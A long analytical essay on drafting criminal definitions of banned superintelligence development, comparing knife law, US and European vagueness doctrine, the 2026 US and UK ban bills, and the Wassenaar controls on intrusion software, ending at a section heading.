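# Legal definitions of prohibited frontier AI development

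## What a ban on AI development has to define

Artificial superintelligence usually means AI that exceeds human ability in most or all cognitive tasks. In September 2026, legislators in the United States and the United Kingdom put forward bills that would make developing it a crime, with prison terms of up to 20 years in the American bill and up to life in the British one. The bills followed the *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. Its signatories, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supports it. A criminal law needs more detail than this thirty-word statement, because people could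 be imprisoned under it. Can legislators define the banned development precisely enough for a court to convict and for a researcher to know beforehand what remains legal?

The work at issue is building frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The law firm Pinsent Masons, in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, uses the term for the capabilities of the very latest models under development, so the models it covers change over time. Developers make these models by training a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. They run it over enormous quantities of text and other data while an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its answers. Further rounds reward the model for following instructions or finishing tasks. Because nobody programs the abilities in directly, a developer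 starting a run knows how much computation it will take, which data it will use and what the company hopes to get, but can only forecast what the finished model will be able to do. A legislator who wants to stop a dangerous system before it exists therefore has to ban something earlier in the process or base the offence on a prediction.

### The parts of a prohibition

The law on carrying knives in England and Wales shows what a criminal ban has to define. Section 139 of the Criminal Justice Act 1988 applies to any article with a blade or a sharp point, except a folding pocketknife with a cutting edge of three inches or less. The offence is having the article in a public place, so the section doesn't cover knives kept at home. The prosecutor must prove that the accused knew about the knife, but not that they wished to hurt anyone. People are exempt if they can show lawful authority or a good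 reason, such as work, religion or national costume, so a chef may carry knives to a shift. Someone must also fill in the details that Parliament left open. Section 141 of the same Act lets the Home Secretary list weapons that nobody may make or sell. "Ninja swords" were added in 2025, in an order that describes them by features such as the length of the blade and the shape of the tip.

Parliament did not define "folding pocketknife", so in *Harris v DPP* (1993) the High Court had to decide whether a folding knife that locks open is one. It decided that it is not, which means a walker needs a good reason to carry a two-inch lock knife.

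The British *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, written by the campaign group ControlAI, has the same five parts. It defines the banned thing, an "artificial superintelligence system", by what the system could do to the authorities of the state. The banned acts are developing such a system, facilitating its development, deploying it and operating it. Prosecutors would have to prove intention or recklessness for development, and intention for deployment and operation. The provisions on exemptions mostly rule them out. A person charged with intentional development could not plead that the work aimed at some benefit, followed a voluntary safety code or was an adjunct to other research. An individual could avoid liability only by showing that they did not intend to take part, could not reasonably have known that they were doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. The Home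 Secretary would supply much of the detail by regulation, including the official list of precursors, meaning the resources, AI skills and research aims that the bill controls because they lead towards superintelligence.

In bills to ban AI development, other terms can widen an offence just as much as "superintelligence", the word public debate tends to focus on. Suppose Parliament had made it a crime to recklessly facilitate the carrying of a knife. Every cutlery shop could then be liable, however exactly the law defined a knife. The British bill does combine recklessness with facilitation, so even a perfect definition of superintelligence would leave a chip supplier, or the developer of a new training method, unsure whether the offence covered their work.

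### How vague a criminal law may be

In the United States, courts refuse to enforce criminal laws that are too vague, because the Constitution guarantees due process. The Supreme Court gave the standard reasons in *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972). People of ordinary intelligence must have a reasonable opportunity to know what the law prohibits, which lawyers call fair notice. Police, judges and juries must also have standards explicit enough to prevent arbitrary enforcement. The Court added that when the line is unclear, people give up lawful speech to stay well away from it. It nonetheless rejected the vagueness challenge brought by Richard Grayned, who had demonstrated outside an Illinois high school. The Court found the city's ban on noise that disturbs or tends to disturb a school session clear enough in its setting, and remarked that nobody can expect mathematical certainty from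 language.

How much clarity the Court demands depends on the law. *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982) upheld a village ordinance that required a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs", though many of the goods were dual-use, such as pipes that could also burn tobacco. The Court tolerates more vagueness in business regulation, because a firm can look up the law beforehand and ask the regulator what it means. It is also more lenient where penalties are civil or the prosecution must prove knowledge, and strictest where a law may inhibit protected speech. Most defendants under an AI ban would be companies with legal departments, or their staff, which favours leniency. But the proposed sentences are among the heaviest in criminal law, and some of the affected work consists of writing and publishing research. Both favour stricter review.

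*Johnson v. United States* (2015) matters most for the AI bills because it concerned a law about risk. The Armed Career Criminal Act raised the sentence for illegally possessing a gun from at most ten years to at least fifteen for anyone with three convictions for violent felonies. Its definition of a violent felony ended with a catch-all for any crime involving conduct that presents "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". The courts had to decide whether this covered one of Samuel Johnson's earlier convictions, for possessing a short-barrelled shotgun. Under earlier decisions, judges had to ignore what Johnson had actually done with the gun, imagine the ordinary case of the crime, estimate how dangerous it was, and compare the result with a threshold that Congress had never stated.

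Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, found that the clause left unclear both how to estimate the risk of an imagined typical crime and how much risk was enough. Either uncertainty might have been tolerable alone, but together they left judges guessing. The Court had taken four cases about the clause in the previous eight years without arriving at a test that lower courts could apply. The majority also rejected the government's argument that the clause was valid because some crimes plainly fell within it. That weakens any defense of a loosely worded ban on superintelligence that relies on one unmistakable example.

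Scalia's majority opinion did not cast doubt on the dozens of criminal laws that use phrases such as "substantial risk" or "unreasonable risk", because a jury applies such a phrase to what the accused did on a particular occasion. The opinion quoted Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote in a 1913 criminal antitrust case that a man's fate often depends on his estimating rightly some matter of degree. Three years after *Johnson*, in *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018), the Court struck down a similar clause that the government was using to deport a man with two burglary convictions. That clause used "substantial risk", a phrase *Johnson* had approved, but it failed because judges again had to apply it to an imagined ordinary version of the crime.

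A jury deciding whether a particular training run carried a substantial risk would be judging real conduct, recorded in logs, budgets and emails, which *Johnson* still allows. But the risk would be the chance of producing a kind of system that has never existed, so there would be no earlier cases to estimate it from. A prosecutor would reply that juries regularly judge unfamiliar risks with the help of expert witnesses. A defence lawyer would point out that experts disagree widely about superintelligence, and ask how the accused could have had fair notice of the risk. This defence looks strong against an offence defined by risk alone, but much weaker against one defined by something a developer can measure before starting.

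British judges work under a different rule with a similar aim, Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which forbids convicting anyone for an act that was not a crime when they committed it. The European Court of Human Rights has interpreted this to require that offences be foreseeable. In *Kokkinakis v. Greece* (1993), it held that people must be able to know from the wording of a law, if need be with the help of the courts' interpretation, which acts make them criminally liable. Greek courts had convicted Minos Kokkinakis, a Jehovah's Witness, of proselytism under a loosely worded statute. He won his case on freedom of religion but lost on Article 7 because settled Greek case law had already made the offence clear enough, whereas a new AI offence would start with no case law to clarify it.

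*Cantoni v. France* (1996) is more encouraging for drafters. French courts had convicted a supermarket manager of selling medicines, which only pharmacies may do, and he complained that the legal definition of a medicine was too uncertain. Trial courts had disagreed about whether products such as vitamin C were medicines. The European Court of Human Rights still found the law foreseeable, reasoning that people who carry on a trade should take special care over its legal risks and get advice where they need it. An AI company would struggle to argue that this standard should not apply to it.

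American and British courts also have different powers over a badly worded ban. An American court can strike down a vague offence, but a British court cannot strike down an Act of Parliament. Under the Human Rights Act 1998, it interprets legislation compatibly with the European Convention on Human Rights as far as it can. Otherwise, it can declare the two incompatible and leave the remedy to Parliament. A badly worded British ban would therefore probably stay in force with a narrower meaning.

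### What makes a definition good

In *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2023), Jonas Schuett, a legal scholar at the Centre for the Governance of AI, sets out requirements for legal definitions. A definition should not be over-inclusive, covering cases that the law's purpose gives no reason to regulate, or under-inclusive, missing cases that its purpose does cover. It should be precise enough to tell clearly whether a given case falls under it, and people without expert knowledge should in principle be able to understand it. It should also be practicable, so that deciding a case takes little effort, and permanent, so that legislators do not have to keep rewriting it as the technology changes. Schuett concludes that existing definitions of "artificial intelligence" do not meet these requirements and advises lawmakers not to use the term to define a law's scope. He recommends that they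 instead start from the risks they want to reduce and name the technical approaches, applications or capabilities that cause them.

A drafter can rarely satisfy all of these requirements at once. The three-inch limit for pocketknives is precise, a police officer can check it with a ruler, and it has lasted since 1988. But blade length is a proxy for danger, and a poor one in marginal cases. The limit allows a folding blade of two and a half inches, which can kill, while the High Court held in *Brooker v DPP* (2005) that a blunt butter knife counts as a bladed article. The "good reason" defence protects a picnicker carrying a butter knife, but it makes the law less precise because nobody can be sure beforehand which reasons a magistrate will accept.

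Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A speed limit of 30 miles an hour is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), Louis Kaplow, a Harvard professor of law and economics, explained that legislators settle what a rule requires before people act, while courts settle what a standard requires afterwards. Rules take more work to write, because somebody has to work out the right answer in advance, but standards take more work to follow and to apply in court. Kaplow concluded that rules are worth the trouble when the same situation comes up often, and standards when cases are rare and unlike one another.

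Frontier training runs are rare and differ from one another, which favors a general standard over a precise rule. Severe punishment is a strong reason to prefer a rule, because researchers who risk long prison sentences will avoid work that an unclear ban might cover, and that work may include safety research that supporters of the ban want. However, a developer can plan a project to fall just under a rule's numerical threshold, and because the field moves fast, a threshold that marked the frontier when Parliament or Congress set it may cover ordinary models a few years later.

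### The draft treaty and the two bills

The oldest of the three main proposals is a treaty to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. Aaron Scher, Peter Barnett and colleagues published the draft in November 2025 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades. A coalition led by the United States and China would cap the computation anyone may use in training and stop research that leads towards superintelligence. Because the treaty is an agreement between states, it sets no prison terms, and each party would have to write the prohibitions into domestic law. If a country continued the prohibited work, the parties could take protective measures against it, up to military action against AI infrastructure. No government has adopted the draft, and Scher and colleagues concede that the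 political will for it does not yet exist.

The American proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, by Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat. They announced the forthcoming bill on 3 September 2026, in the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, and unveiled it on 23 September. The bill would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence, and would pause work on the most advanced ordinary AI. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the pause would begin immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules, after which companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

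The bill would punish attempts to violate or evade its prohibitions as well as actual violations. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill by Sanders and Casar, gives a maximum sentence of 20 years in prison for individuals and compares this with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which normally means forced dissolution.

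Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but before the November midterm elections the Associated Press, in a report that ran as Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), gave it long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. President Donald Trump had told the United Nations that same week that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, as Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported. Brendan Steinhauser, a campaigner at the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach". If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and the sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

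ControlAI published its Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in Britain on 7 September 2026, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel presented it to the House of Commons the next day. He used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech in favour of a new law. Such bills seldom pass without government support, and MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) noted that members often propose them to raise awareness. Sobel wrote beforehand that the bill would compel the government to confront the threat, which he wanted ministers to treat as a national security priority.

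The government declined to back the bill. Ministers did not consider a ban the right approach, though *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that they were exploring narrower measures against risks to national security. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had just given Parliament an account of the summer's incidents with runaway AI agents. In it, he promised security guidance, more work by the government's AI Security Institute, and money for biosecurity and incident response, but not a ban (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, then wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in support of the bill (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

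Parliament had scheduled the second reading, the first full debate on a bill's principles, for Friday 13 November, but it probably did not take place. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) described a debate on 19 November as the first on that subject in the Commons chamber, and MPs often run out of time on Fridays before they reach every bill on the list. The government's tone has changed since September. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Burnham told a committee of senior MPs on 30 November that humans must always retain control over AI systems, but the government has not yet turned this principle into an offence.

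The penalties in the UK superintelligence bill go beyond the American ones. An individual could receive a life sentence for developing, deploying or operating a superintelligence, or for intentionally pursuing a listed research aim such as automating AI research. A company could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, plus up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day the offence continues. The court would also have to order the forfeiture of the model weights, training data, code and hardware involved, and then their destruction unless investigators need them. Concealing information from the authorities would carry a prison sentence of up to two years.

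ControlAI's version contains some careless cross-references, even though it provides for life sentences. Clause 20 sets the fine for an offence "under section 13(7)", but clause 13(7) requires the Home Secretary to keep the evidence for the safety rules under review. The offence of breaking those rules is in clause 13(9). Clause 6(3), which explains when an AI system acts autonomously enough to count, refers to itself instead of the subsection before it. Parliamentary clerks and committees routinely fix such errors, and these may already be fixed in the official version.

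## Defining by technical function: the Wassenaar rules on intrusion software

A legal definition can describe how a system works instead of predicting what it will do. Engineers can then compare the definition with the code, and courts do not have to guess at anyone's motives. Governments tried this with spyware in December 2013, when the 41 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls, agreed to require licences for products connected with "intrusion software", defined by its technical function. Computer security researchers found that the definition described much of their own work, and the members took four years to agree on changes to fix it.

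### Why governments acted against spyware

The Wassenaar Arrangement dates from 1996. Its members, including the United States, Russia and almost all of the European Union, keep common lists of weapons and dual-use goods that nobody should export without a government licence. They revise the lists by consensus every December. The Arrangement is not a treaty and is not binding, so each member writes the changes into its own law and decides for itself which exports to approve. A licence requirement is milder than a ban, because a company may sell a listed product abroad once officials agree. Exporting without the licence is still a crime, and American law now allows up to 20 years in prison for doing it wilfully, the same maximum as the Sanders–Casar bill.

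*Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018) recounts how the Arab Spring of 2011 exposed repressive governments' use of Western software to spy on dissidents. The Wassenaar states then added surveillance products to their control lists. The French company Amesys had supplied Muammar Gaddafi's Libya with an internet-monitoring system called Eagle. FinFisher, a commercial spyware product, had allegedly been used against 77 computers in Bahrain, including those of human rights lawyers and politicians. *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (Privacy International, 2015) describes both cases. Privacy International, a London campaign group, had pressed the British government to act. Britain then steered the control on intrusion software through the negotiations, while France backed a separate control on systems that monitor internet traffic in bulk.

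The French control caused little trouble. It covers only systems that perform every function on a list, and American officials expected five or six products to need licences under it.

### The definition and the two-step design

Software had to meet two conditions to count as intrusion software. First, it had to be "specially designed or modified" to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs and firewalls, or to defeat protective countermeasures, which are techniques for running code safely. One common countermeasure shuffles where a program's parts sit in memory so that an attacker cannot predict where to find them. Another, sandboxing, limits what a program can reach on the machine.

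Second, the software had to extract data, change system or user data, or alter a program's "standard execution path" so that the program carries out instructions from outside. The execution path is the sequence of instructions a program runs, and many break-ins work by diverting it.

The members explicitly excluded several kinds of product, including debuggers, copy-protection software and hypervisors, which run one computer inside another. The definition did not depend on the software's purpose or on whether the computer's owner had agreed to the software.

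The members controlled systems and programs made specifically to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software. They also controlled the "technology" for developing intrusion software, but not intrusion software itself. In export law, technology means technical information, such as a written explanation of how to build an attack. General notes to the lists exempted basic scientific research and anything in the public domain.

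British officials told Privacy International why the rules control the equipment used to deliver intrusion software and not the software itself. Researchers send one another samples of malicious software to study, and a control on the software would have hindered their work. It might also have required a licence from anyone who crossed a border with an infected laptop. The drafters were aiming at the delivery equipment, which spyware companies sell along with the program that ends up on a victim's device. FinFisher's customers, for example, could plant its spyware through fake updates, fake websites and USB sticks. The American regulator later applied the distinction very literally. According to *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls to Combat Malicious Cyber Activities*, a briefing by the law firm Akin Gump, intrusion software needs no licence even if its makers designed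 it to deliver other intrusion software.

### Five programs under the 2013 text

An automatic updater meets the second condition because it changes system data when it replaces parts of a program with newer code from the internet. But an ordinary updater does not avoid detection or defeat protections, so it is not intrusion software. Updaters from third parties are harder to classify. In a comment to the American government, Bratus (2015), a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, pointed out that power companies and financial firms run software that can be twenty years old or more, and that its makers may no longer support it. Other firms write the patches, and a patch has to get past the old program's integrity checks to install itself. Under the 2013 wording, such a patch looks like intrusion software, and the tool that distributes it would need a licence.

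A debugger lets a programmer halt a running program and inspect it. It inserts breakpoints, which divert the program from its normal path, but the definition excludes debuggers by name. In *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software…*, Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014) doubted that this exclusion was enough, because it covers finished products, whereas progress in debugging happens in components that developers may release separately. They imagined a judge deciding that a breakpoint module without a graphical interface is not a debugger. That seems unlikely, since programmers have used debuggers without graphical interfaces for decades, but a company shipping such a module in 2014 had no ruling to rely on.

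Many security products work by hooking, which means intercepting another program's operations and routing them through the product's own code. BlackIce, the first personal firewall for Windows, patched the operating system in this way when installed. Microsoft's Detours, a hooking library, rewrites Windows functions in memory. Bratus and colleagues concluded that Detours squarely fits the definition. Detours does alter the execution path, but that satisfies only the second condition, and it is less clear that anyone designed it to defeat a protective countermeasure. Their argument about software that patches a running program is stronger. Such software must first find the addresses that the operating system has shuffled, which undoes the shuffling. The 2013 text did not define "defeat". If undoing the shuffling counts as defeating a countermeasure, an antivirus product could be intrusion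 software, and the console a company uses to manage it could need a licence.

Companies hire penetration testers to break into their systems and report how they did it. Commercial frameworks such as Canvas help testers generate attack code, deliver it and control the machine afterwards. The attack code is intrusion software, so the framework needs an export licence. Metasploit does much the same, but its free version needs no licence because anyone can download it. An American bank would therefore have to wait for a licence to test its Frankfurt branch with Canvas, while any country's secret police could download Metasploit without one.

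Commercial spyware such as FinFisher also meets both conditions, because the part on the victim's device hides from antivirus programs and copies messages. That part needs no licence, but the server that controls it and the tools that plant it do. The drafters intended this result, but the same reasoning applies to the penetration-testing framework. A tester, unlike a spy, has the permission of the computer's owner, but the definition did not depend on permission.

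### The American proposal of 2015

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses dual-use exports for the US Department of Commerce, proposed its version of the controls on 20 May 2015 in the Federal Register notice *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015). The proposal went further than the international text. It required a licence for every destination except Canada and withdrew the usual exception for mass-market software. The controlled products included penetration-testing tools, and the controlled technology included "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers and network-capable devices". The bureau conceded that it did not know what the impact would be, and asked companies whether the rule would harm legitimate research.

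The proposal also included a presumption that officials would refuse licences for products with "rootkit or zero-day exploit capabilities". A zero-day exploit is, roughly, an attack on a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, and a rootkit is software that embeds itself in an operating system and changes how it behaves. The bureau defined neither term. Bratus objected that both are jargon whose meaning depends on who is speaking. To an academic, a zero-day is any flaw nobody has described before, so every publishable finding counts as one. Antivirus products, including Kaspersky's, have used rootkit techniques. The American digital-rights group EFF (2015) added that researchers prove that a flaw is real with the same tools that others use to develop zero-days for sale, so the results differ only in whether they are for sale.

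The bureau tried to calm the critics with a list of 32 frequently asked questions, as Covington's *Cyber surveillance* (2018) recounts. Some answers were reassuring, because exploits (including zero-days), antivirus software and talks at open conferences would not need a licence. Others made the rule look worse, because a multinational company would need a licence to send a controlled tool to its own foreign office, and a laboratory would need one to share controlled technical information with a foreign student in the United States.

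The answer about reporting flaws caused the most difficulty. A researcher could send an exploit to a foreign software company without a licence, but might need one to explain how to develop it, unless the researcher meant to publish the explanation. Bratus replied that the explanation is the valuable part. A company that receives only the attack code tends to write a patch that stops that code but leaves the underlying weakness in place. Publishing does not solve the problem when the flaw is in a power station's control system, since the fix may take months and the operator will want secrecy until then.

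The bureau also wrote that it knew of no defensive products, apart from penetration-testing tools, that the rule would cover. Bratus gave several examples of such products. Analysts study captured malware by running it inside a sealed environment that exchanges signals with it, which makes the environment software that communicates with intrusion software. Cisco had just released a tool that broke into TeslaCrypt, a program criminals used to lock people's files for ransom, to recover the key. Any product built to deliver that tool to victims would have needed a licence.

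The department had received more than 260 comments by the end of the 60-day comment period, virtually all of them negative, according to testimony by Assistant Secretary Kevin Wolf quoted in *United States to Renegotiate Controls on Intrusion Software* (Hall, 2016). The bureau later put the total at almost 300 and sorted the objections into three groups (Federal Register, 2022). Commenters thought the entries were too broad and failed to describe the items the bureau meant to control. They also thought licensing would burden legitimate trade, and they feared that the control on technology could cripple research.

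Cisco, Google, Symantec and FireEye were among the critics. Symantec wrote that its American staff might need a licence for anything beyond a cursory conversation with colleagues abroad about a new flaw. Synack, a security company that works with researchers in 35 countries, called such a rule fatal to its business (Lemos 2015, *Tech Allies Lobby to Keep U.S. Rule From Fettering Security Research*). These companies had a commercial interest in avoiding paperwork, but their examples were specific. The bureau did not defend the draft, and in late July 2015 it announced that it would write another. More than a hundred members of Congress also wrote to the White House to oppose the proposal.

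### The contest in Japan

Japan's rule was already in force, and in September 2015 it drove Hewlett-Packard out of the mobile edition of Pwn2Own, a hacking contest planned for Tokyo that November. Contestants at Pwn2Own win money by breaking into phones and web browsers. HP's Zero Day Initiative sponsored the contest, bought every flaw that the winners demonstrated, and immediately passed the details to the affected manufacturers. Jewel Timpe, HP's senior manager for threat research, told the news site Threatpost that the company saw no quick and easy way to obtain licences in real time, as the contest required. The organiser called the withdrawal the first "bona fide research casualty" of the new wording in *PacSec (Tokyo Nov 11-12): PWN2OWN Mobile first casualty of Wassenaar* (Ruiu, 2015).

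Ruiu also vouched for a report that HP had spent more than $1 million on legal advice about the rules. Timpe would not confirm the figure, but *Pardon the "Intrusion"*, from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, soon repeated it as fact.

Ruiu and Timpe agreed that Canada had written much clearer rules from the same international text. HP had sponsored the contest in Vancouver that spring and expected to do so again. But contestants there were warned that exploits were "export controlled items" and told to consult counsel, according to Help Net Security's *Pwn2Own 2015*. The negotiators had deliberately left exploits uncontrolled, so either the warning was mistaken or HP's lawyers were thinking of the explanations that winners hand over with their exploits. In either case, a distinction that seemed clear to the negotiators was not clear to people who had to act on it.

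### The narrower British reading

Privacy International argued that much of the alarm was about the American draft rather than the Wassenaar rules. It read the controls as covering only a small class of products, the equipment that creates, delivers and instructs spyware. BIS officials had assured the group that they did not intend to restrict research on exploits, or even their sale. Privacy International also opposed controls on exploits because, it said, researchers and companies need exploits to test their own defences.

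Britain had been applying the controls since the start of 2015 without comparable protest. The responsible department told Privacy International that the controls did not cover zero-day exploits, the reporting of flaws, software for unlocking iPhones, or fuzzers, which feed a program random input until it crashes. EFF opposed the definition but agreed that the British version was much narrower than the American one. There were also early signs that the controls reached their targets. The Italian spyware company Hacking Team announced that it was complying, and German officials had received applications to export spyware.

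The British experience is good evidence that a sensible regulator can run a licensing scheme on a loose definition, but weaker evidence for the definition itself. The British limits came from officials' interpretation, which they explained in correspondence. Privacy International admitted that it had warned from the start that governments could misread the text, and Vupen, a French company that sold exploits to governments, insisted that the same words covered all exploits. An exporter can ask the licensing office which reading it follows, but a defendant in a criminal trial may find that the prosecutor and the judge follow another.

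### Repairs, 2016 to 2022

On 1 March 2016 the commerce secretary, Penny Pritzker, informed the companies and associations that had commented of a US proposal that the Arrangement drop the control on technology for developing intrusion software altogether. This needed the consent of all 41 members, most of which already had the controls in their law. At the plenary in December 2016 the American team could not get agreement even on narrower wording.

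The members agreed on changes a year later. The phrase "command and control", which fits someone directing an attack better than an analyst observing one, replaced the words about operating and communicating with intrusion software. The members also excluded software that only provides updates, as long as the system's owner or administrator authorises the update and the result is not itself intrusion software. Finally, they lifted the control on technology for "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response".

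Both new terms depend on who receives the information. Vulnerability disclosure means identifying or reporting a flaw to people "responsible for conducting or coordinating remediation", or analysing it with them, in order to fix it. Cyber incident response means exchanging necessary information about an incident with people who have the same responsibility. Katie Moussouris, one of two outside specialists who advised the negotiators, wrote in *Serious progress made on the Wassenaar Arrangement for global cybersecurity* (The Hill) that without these exclusions, paperwork could have delayed the response to an attack like the WannaCry worm by days or weeks. Hinck was more cautious, noting that the definition of intrusion software was still broad and that doubts remained about legitimate tools that serve neither purpose.

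The 2017 text is somewhat more lenient towards the five programs. A third-party updater is exempt if the owner agrees to it. The debugger was already exempt. The status of the antivirus product that hooks other programs is still doubtful, because "defeat" remains undefined. The spyware and the commercial penetration-testing framework still need licences, the framework because it commands the attack code it delivers.

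The United States dealt with penetration testing separately, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (21 October 2021). This rule adopted the 2017 text and added a licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, which lets companies send controlled products to most countries without applying for a licence. The exception does not cover countries under the strictest American embargoes. It also excludes government customers in a longer list of countries of concern, including China and Russia, apart from some allowances for investigating attacks. In some of those countries it excludes private customers too, except banks, insurers, hospitals, subsidiaries of American companies and anyone disclosing flaws or responding to incidents. Exporters cannot use the exception if they know, or have reason to know, that somebody will use the product on a computer system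 without its owner's authorisation.

The bureau estimated that the whole rule would lead to 170 more licence applications a year, at a total cost of $2,520 in staff time. One commenter called this a gross underestimate, but nobody offered another figure. The estimate covers only the half-hour needed to fill in each application, and leaves out the cost of lawyers to work out whether a company must apply.

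The rule drew 12 comments, compared with almost 300 in 2015. Several commenters found it complicated, and in May 2022 the bureau issued a final version that replaced a vague definition of "government end user" with a detailed list, reworded a double negative, and corrected an error that had made the exception wider than intended. The American controls had taken effect on 7 March 2022, more than eight years after the members agreed on them.

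### Effects on research and on spyware sales

HP's withdrawal is the best evidence that the controls hindered research, but it shows only temporary harm. The Zero Day Initiative was back in Tokyo on 31 October 2017, when *Welcome to Mobile Pwn2Own 2017* (Childs, 2017) announced prizes of more than $500,000 and predicted the largest mobile contest yet. That was over a month before the members agreed on the exclusions, so the new wording cannot explain the return. By then the initiative belonged to Trend Micro, a Tokyo-based security company that may have found Japanese export officials easier to deal with. The rest of the case for harm is mostly predictions about an American rule that never took effect.

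Complaints continued after 2017, on a smaller scale. One company told the bureau in 2021 that the exception would discourage work with foreign bug hunters, because exporters would have to check whether each one was acting for a government. The bureau agreed that exporters would sometimes have to check, but kept the requirement because it considered it too narrow to do much damage. Another commenter noted that researchers often share information about flaws without a particular fix in mind, which the definition of vulnerability disclosure does not cover. The bureau replied that many of the activities commenters mentioned were not controlled anyway. People may also have avoided some work without telling the bureau, and the comments would not show this.

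The evidence on spyware is also unfavourable to the controls. Hinck noted in January 2018 that revelations of European spyware sales to Middle Eastern dictators had continued. Israel is not a member but adopts the Wassenaar lists automatically. Its defence ministry licensed exports of Pegasus, the NSO Group's phone spyware, which a consortium of newspapers in 2021 linked to the surveillance of journalists and activists in many countries. Greece acknowledged in 2022 that it had licensed the export of another spyware product, Predator, to Madagascar. The definition worked in these cases, since the companies had to apply for licences, but governments approved the sales, which they could not do under a ban.

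The best example of the controls working comes from Germany, where Munich prosecutors in May 2023 charged four former managers of the FinFisher group with selling surveillance software to Turkey without an export licence. The wording was clear enough to support criminal charges over a product that the drafters had in mind from the beginning.

### From spyware to AI

All the repairs rely on something other than technique. The exclusion for updates depends on the owner's permission, the exclusion for disclosing flaws depends on the recipient and the purpose, and the American exception depends on the customer and on what the exporter has reason to know. Bratus and colleagues faced the same problem in 2014, when they proposed controlling "exfiltration software" instead. They defined it mainly as software designed to transmit data that it did not create, unless the data's creator or the computer's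 user had given informed permission, or the system had handed over the data as part of its "routine and expected behavior". This describes spyware better, because spying requires obtaining data. But an email program also transmits data that it did not create, so the definition relies mostly on permission to distinguish spyware from ordinary software.

The French control on internet monitoring is the exception. It succeeded because its drafters could start from an existing product, Amesys's Eagle, list what it did, and cover only systems that did all of it. Nobody can make such a list for a superintelligence, because nobody has built one.

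Existing AI also gives a drafter few distinctive features to describe, since the most advanced models come from broadly the same methods as ordinary ones. A ban on software that adjusts a neural network's weights to improve its performance would cover every training run, including those for spam filters and phone keyboards. A ban on a newer technique, such as using one model to write training data for another, would be narrower for a time. But small companies and university groups also use that technique to make cheap models, and a determined developer could look for a different route to the same result. The owner's permission, which eventually gave the spyware negotiators a usable distinction, would not help here, because everyone building a superintelligence would presumably have agreed to it and the danger would be to everybody else.

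The Wassenaar control on technology for developing intrusion software is the part of the text closest to the AI bills. It alarmed researchers because it covered explanations as well as products, and it was the first part the United States tried to delete. The UK superintelligence bill would likewise control AI skills and research aims as precursors. A researcher who describes a more efficient way of training models would be in a similar position to one who explained an exploit in 2015, but would have no licensing office to ask. The overly broad export rules caused companies delays, legal fees and one missed contest, whereas an overly broad permanent ban would end whatever legitimate work its definition covered.

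Only a small number of companies train frontier models, so a government could test a draft definition on the projects of every one of them. This would be harder for security software, which thousands of people write, but the Wassenaar negotiators did not test their definition beforehand. Alan Cohn, a lawyer at Steptoe & Johnson, blamed the problem on the lack of any input from industry or academia, and Moussouris and her colleague joined the talks only in June 2016. The 60-day American comment period produced the objections that mattered. If the members had asked for comments before December 2013, they could have met those objections by editing a draft. Instead, they needed 41 governments to agree to reopen a text that most of them had already made law.

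## Defining by capability

A capability-based definition forbids a system for what it can do, so a developer cannot escape it by switching to a different training technique. The Wassenaar negotiators instead described how a program works. All the proposals against superintelligence rely on capability somewhere. Some clauses compare the system with human beings, while others name an outcome it could bring about, such as the overthrow of a government, or list particular skills, such as breaking into computers. The wording determines how close a ban's threshold is to existing models, and the sponsors of the American bill moved their threshold within three weeks of announcing the bill.

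### Comparison with human ability

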